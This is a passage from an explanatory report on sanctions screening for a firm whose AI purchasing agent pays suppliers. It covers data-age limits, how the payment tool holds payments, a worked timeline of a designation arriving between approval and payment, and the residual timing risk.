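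| **Log entry** | List version, date of ownership data, supplier's registration number and bank account, matching settings, result | Credential number, version of the revocation list, expiry date, result | Search terms, model, lot and serial numbers, delivery address, result |
| **Later rescreening** | All suppliers, waiting orders and recent payments after every change | Open orders after every revocation | All past purchases after every new recall, for as long as the goods are in use |

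The 15-minute limit comes from the cost model, in which the data for the large payment to a high-risk supplier could be at most about 18 minutes old when payments bunched as they did at MidFirst. The limit is slightly stricter than that, but still long enough that a short interruption at the government's website will not hold up every payment. The firm has to measure the data's age from when it last confirmed that it had the publisher's current version, rather than from the vendor's latest delivery, because Wise's vendor took almost 14 hours to add a name. The firm should therefore download the government's list itself and use the vendor for ownership data and name matching.

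Ownership data get a longer limit only because nobody updates them every minute. Before a large first payment, a person should also check for recent news of a sale. That check would have revealed Okko's new owner.

Like a card issuer, the firm accepts some risk, but only on the dealer credential list. If the firm buys from a dealer that the manufacturer dropped yesterday, it may lose the warranty on a few heaters. The £2,000 cap, which applies to all agents together, limits that loss.

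Every check must return "match", "no match" or "could not check". An error, an empty reply or a timeout counts as "could not check". The payment tool proceeds only if the result is "no match" and the data is within the age limit, or if the capped exception for dealer credentials applies. When the tool holds a payment, it blocks all payments to that supplier by any method, including company cards. It returns a case number to the agent and an instruction not to try another method. If nobody reviews the case within an hour, the hold stays in place and the software alerts a second person.

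A reviewer's decision that a match is false applies only to the list entry and supplier record the reviewer saw. Starling has since changed its alert system so that, when the list changes, it does not miss a customer who resembles an earlier match. The firm should also plant test names and make lookups fail on purpose, and carry each test through until the payment tool stops a test payment.

### A designation between approval and payment

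Suppose these rules are in place and the government sanctions the heater supplier after a manager has approved an order. The times and version numbers are invented.

1. At 09:00, the agent chooses the supplier. All three checks pass, and the firm's copy of the sanctions list is version 812.
2. At 09:20, a manager approves the order. The payment software attaches the version number, the supplier's registration number and its bank account to the approval.
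3. At 11:00, the government publishes version 813, which includes the supplier.
4. At 11:02, an email alert triggers a download. The software compares the changed entries with the firm's suppliers and waiting orders, finds a match, voids the approval and holds all payments to the supplier.
5. At 11:10, the supplier confirms that the heaters are in stock, and the agent calls the payment tool. The tool refuses to pay and returns the case number.
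6. At 11:30, a compliance officer compares registration numbers and confirms the match. The firm blocks the supplier, and the agent starts looking for another one.

If the email had never arrived, either the query that runs every five minutes or the live query at 11:10 would have found the new version. If the officer had found the match false, the tool would have repeated all three checks before paying.

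The result can still differ if the payment comes earlier or the government's website is down. In the two outage rows below, the firm last confirmed its copy at 10:56.

| Payment tool checks at | Government's website | Firm's copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:59:57 | Working | Version 812, which is current | Pays, and the money arrives at 11:00:05 |
| 11:01 | Down | Version 812, confirmed 5 minutes ago | Pays a listed supplier |
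| 11:10 | Working | Version 813 | Holds |
| 11:20 | Down | Version 812, confirmed 24 minutes ago | Holds |

When everything works, the remaining gap is the time an instant transfer may take, about ten seconds. A supplier with a 1 in 50 yearly chance of being sanctioned has about a 1 in 160 million chance of being sanctioned in a particular ten seconds. During an outage, the gap grows to 15 minutes plus the transfer time. A slower transfer that waits in the bank's queue for six hours adds those six hours to the gap, unless the bank checks again or the firm can cancel in time.

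These figures count from when the government publishes the name. A designation can take legal effect up to a working day earlier, even if the government meets its target, and during that time the firm has no published listing to check against. If the designation concerns a new owner of the supplier, the gap lasts until the sale appears in the ownership data, which could take weeks. The firm can discover such payments only by rescreening them later. It should then report them promptly, since OFSI treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and counted it in favour of both Wise and Vanquis.
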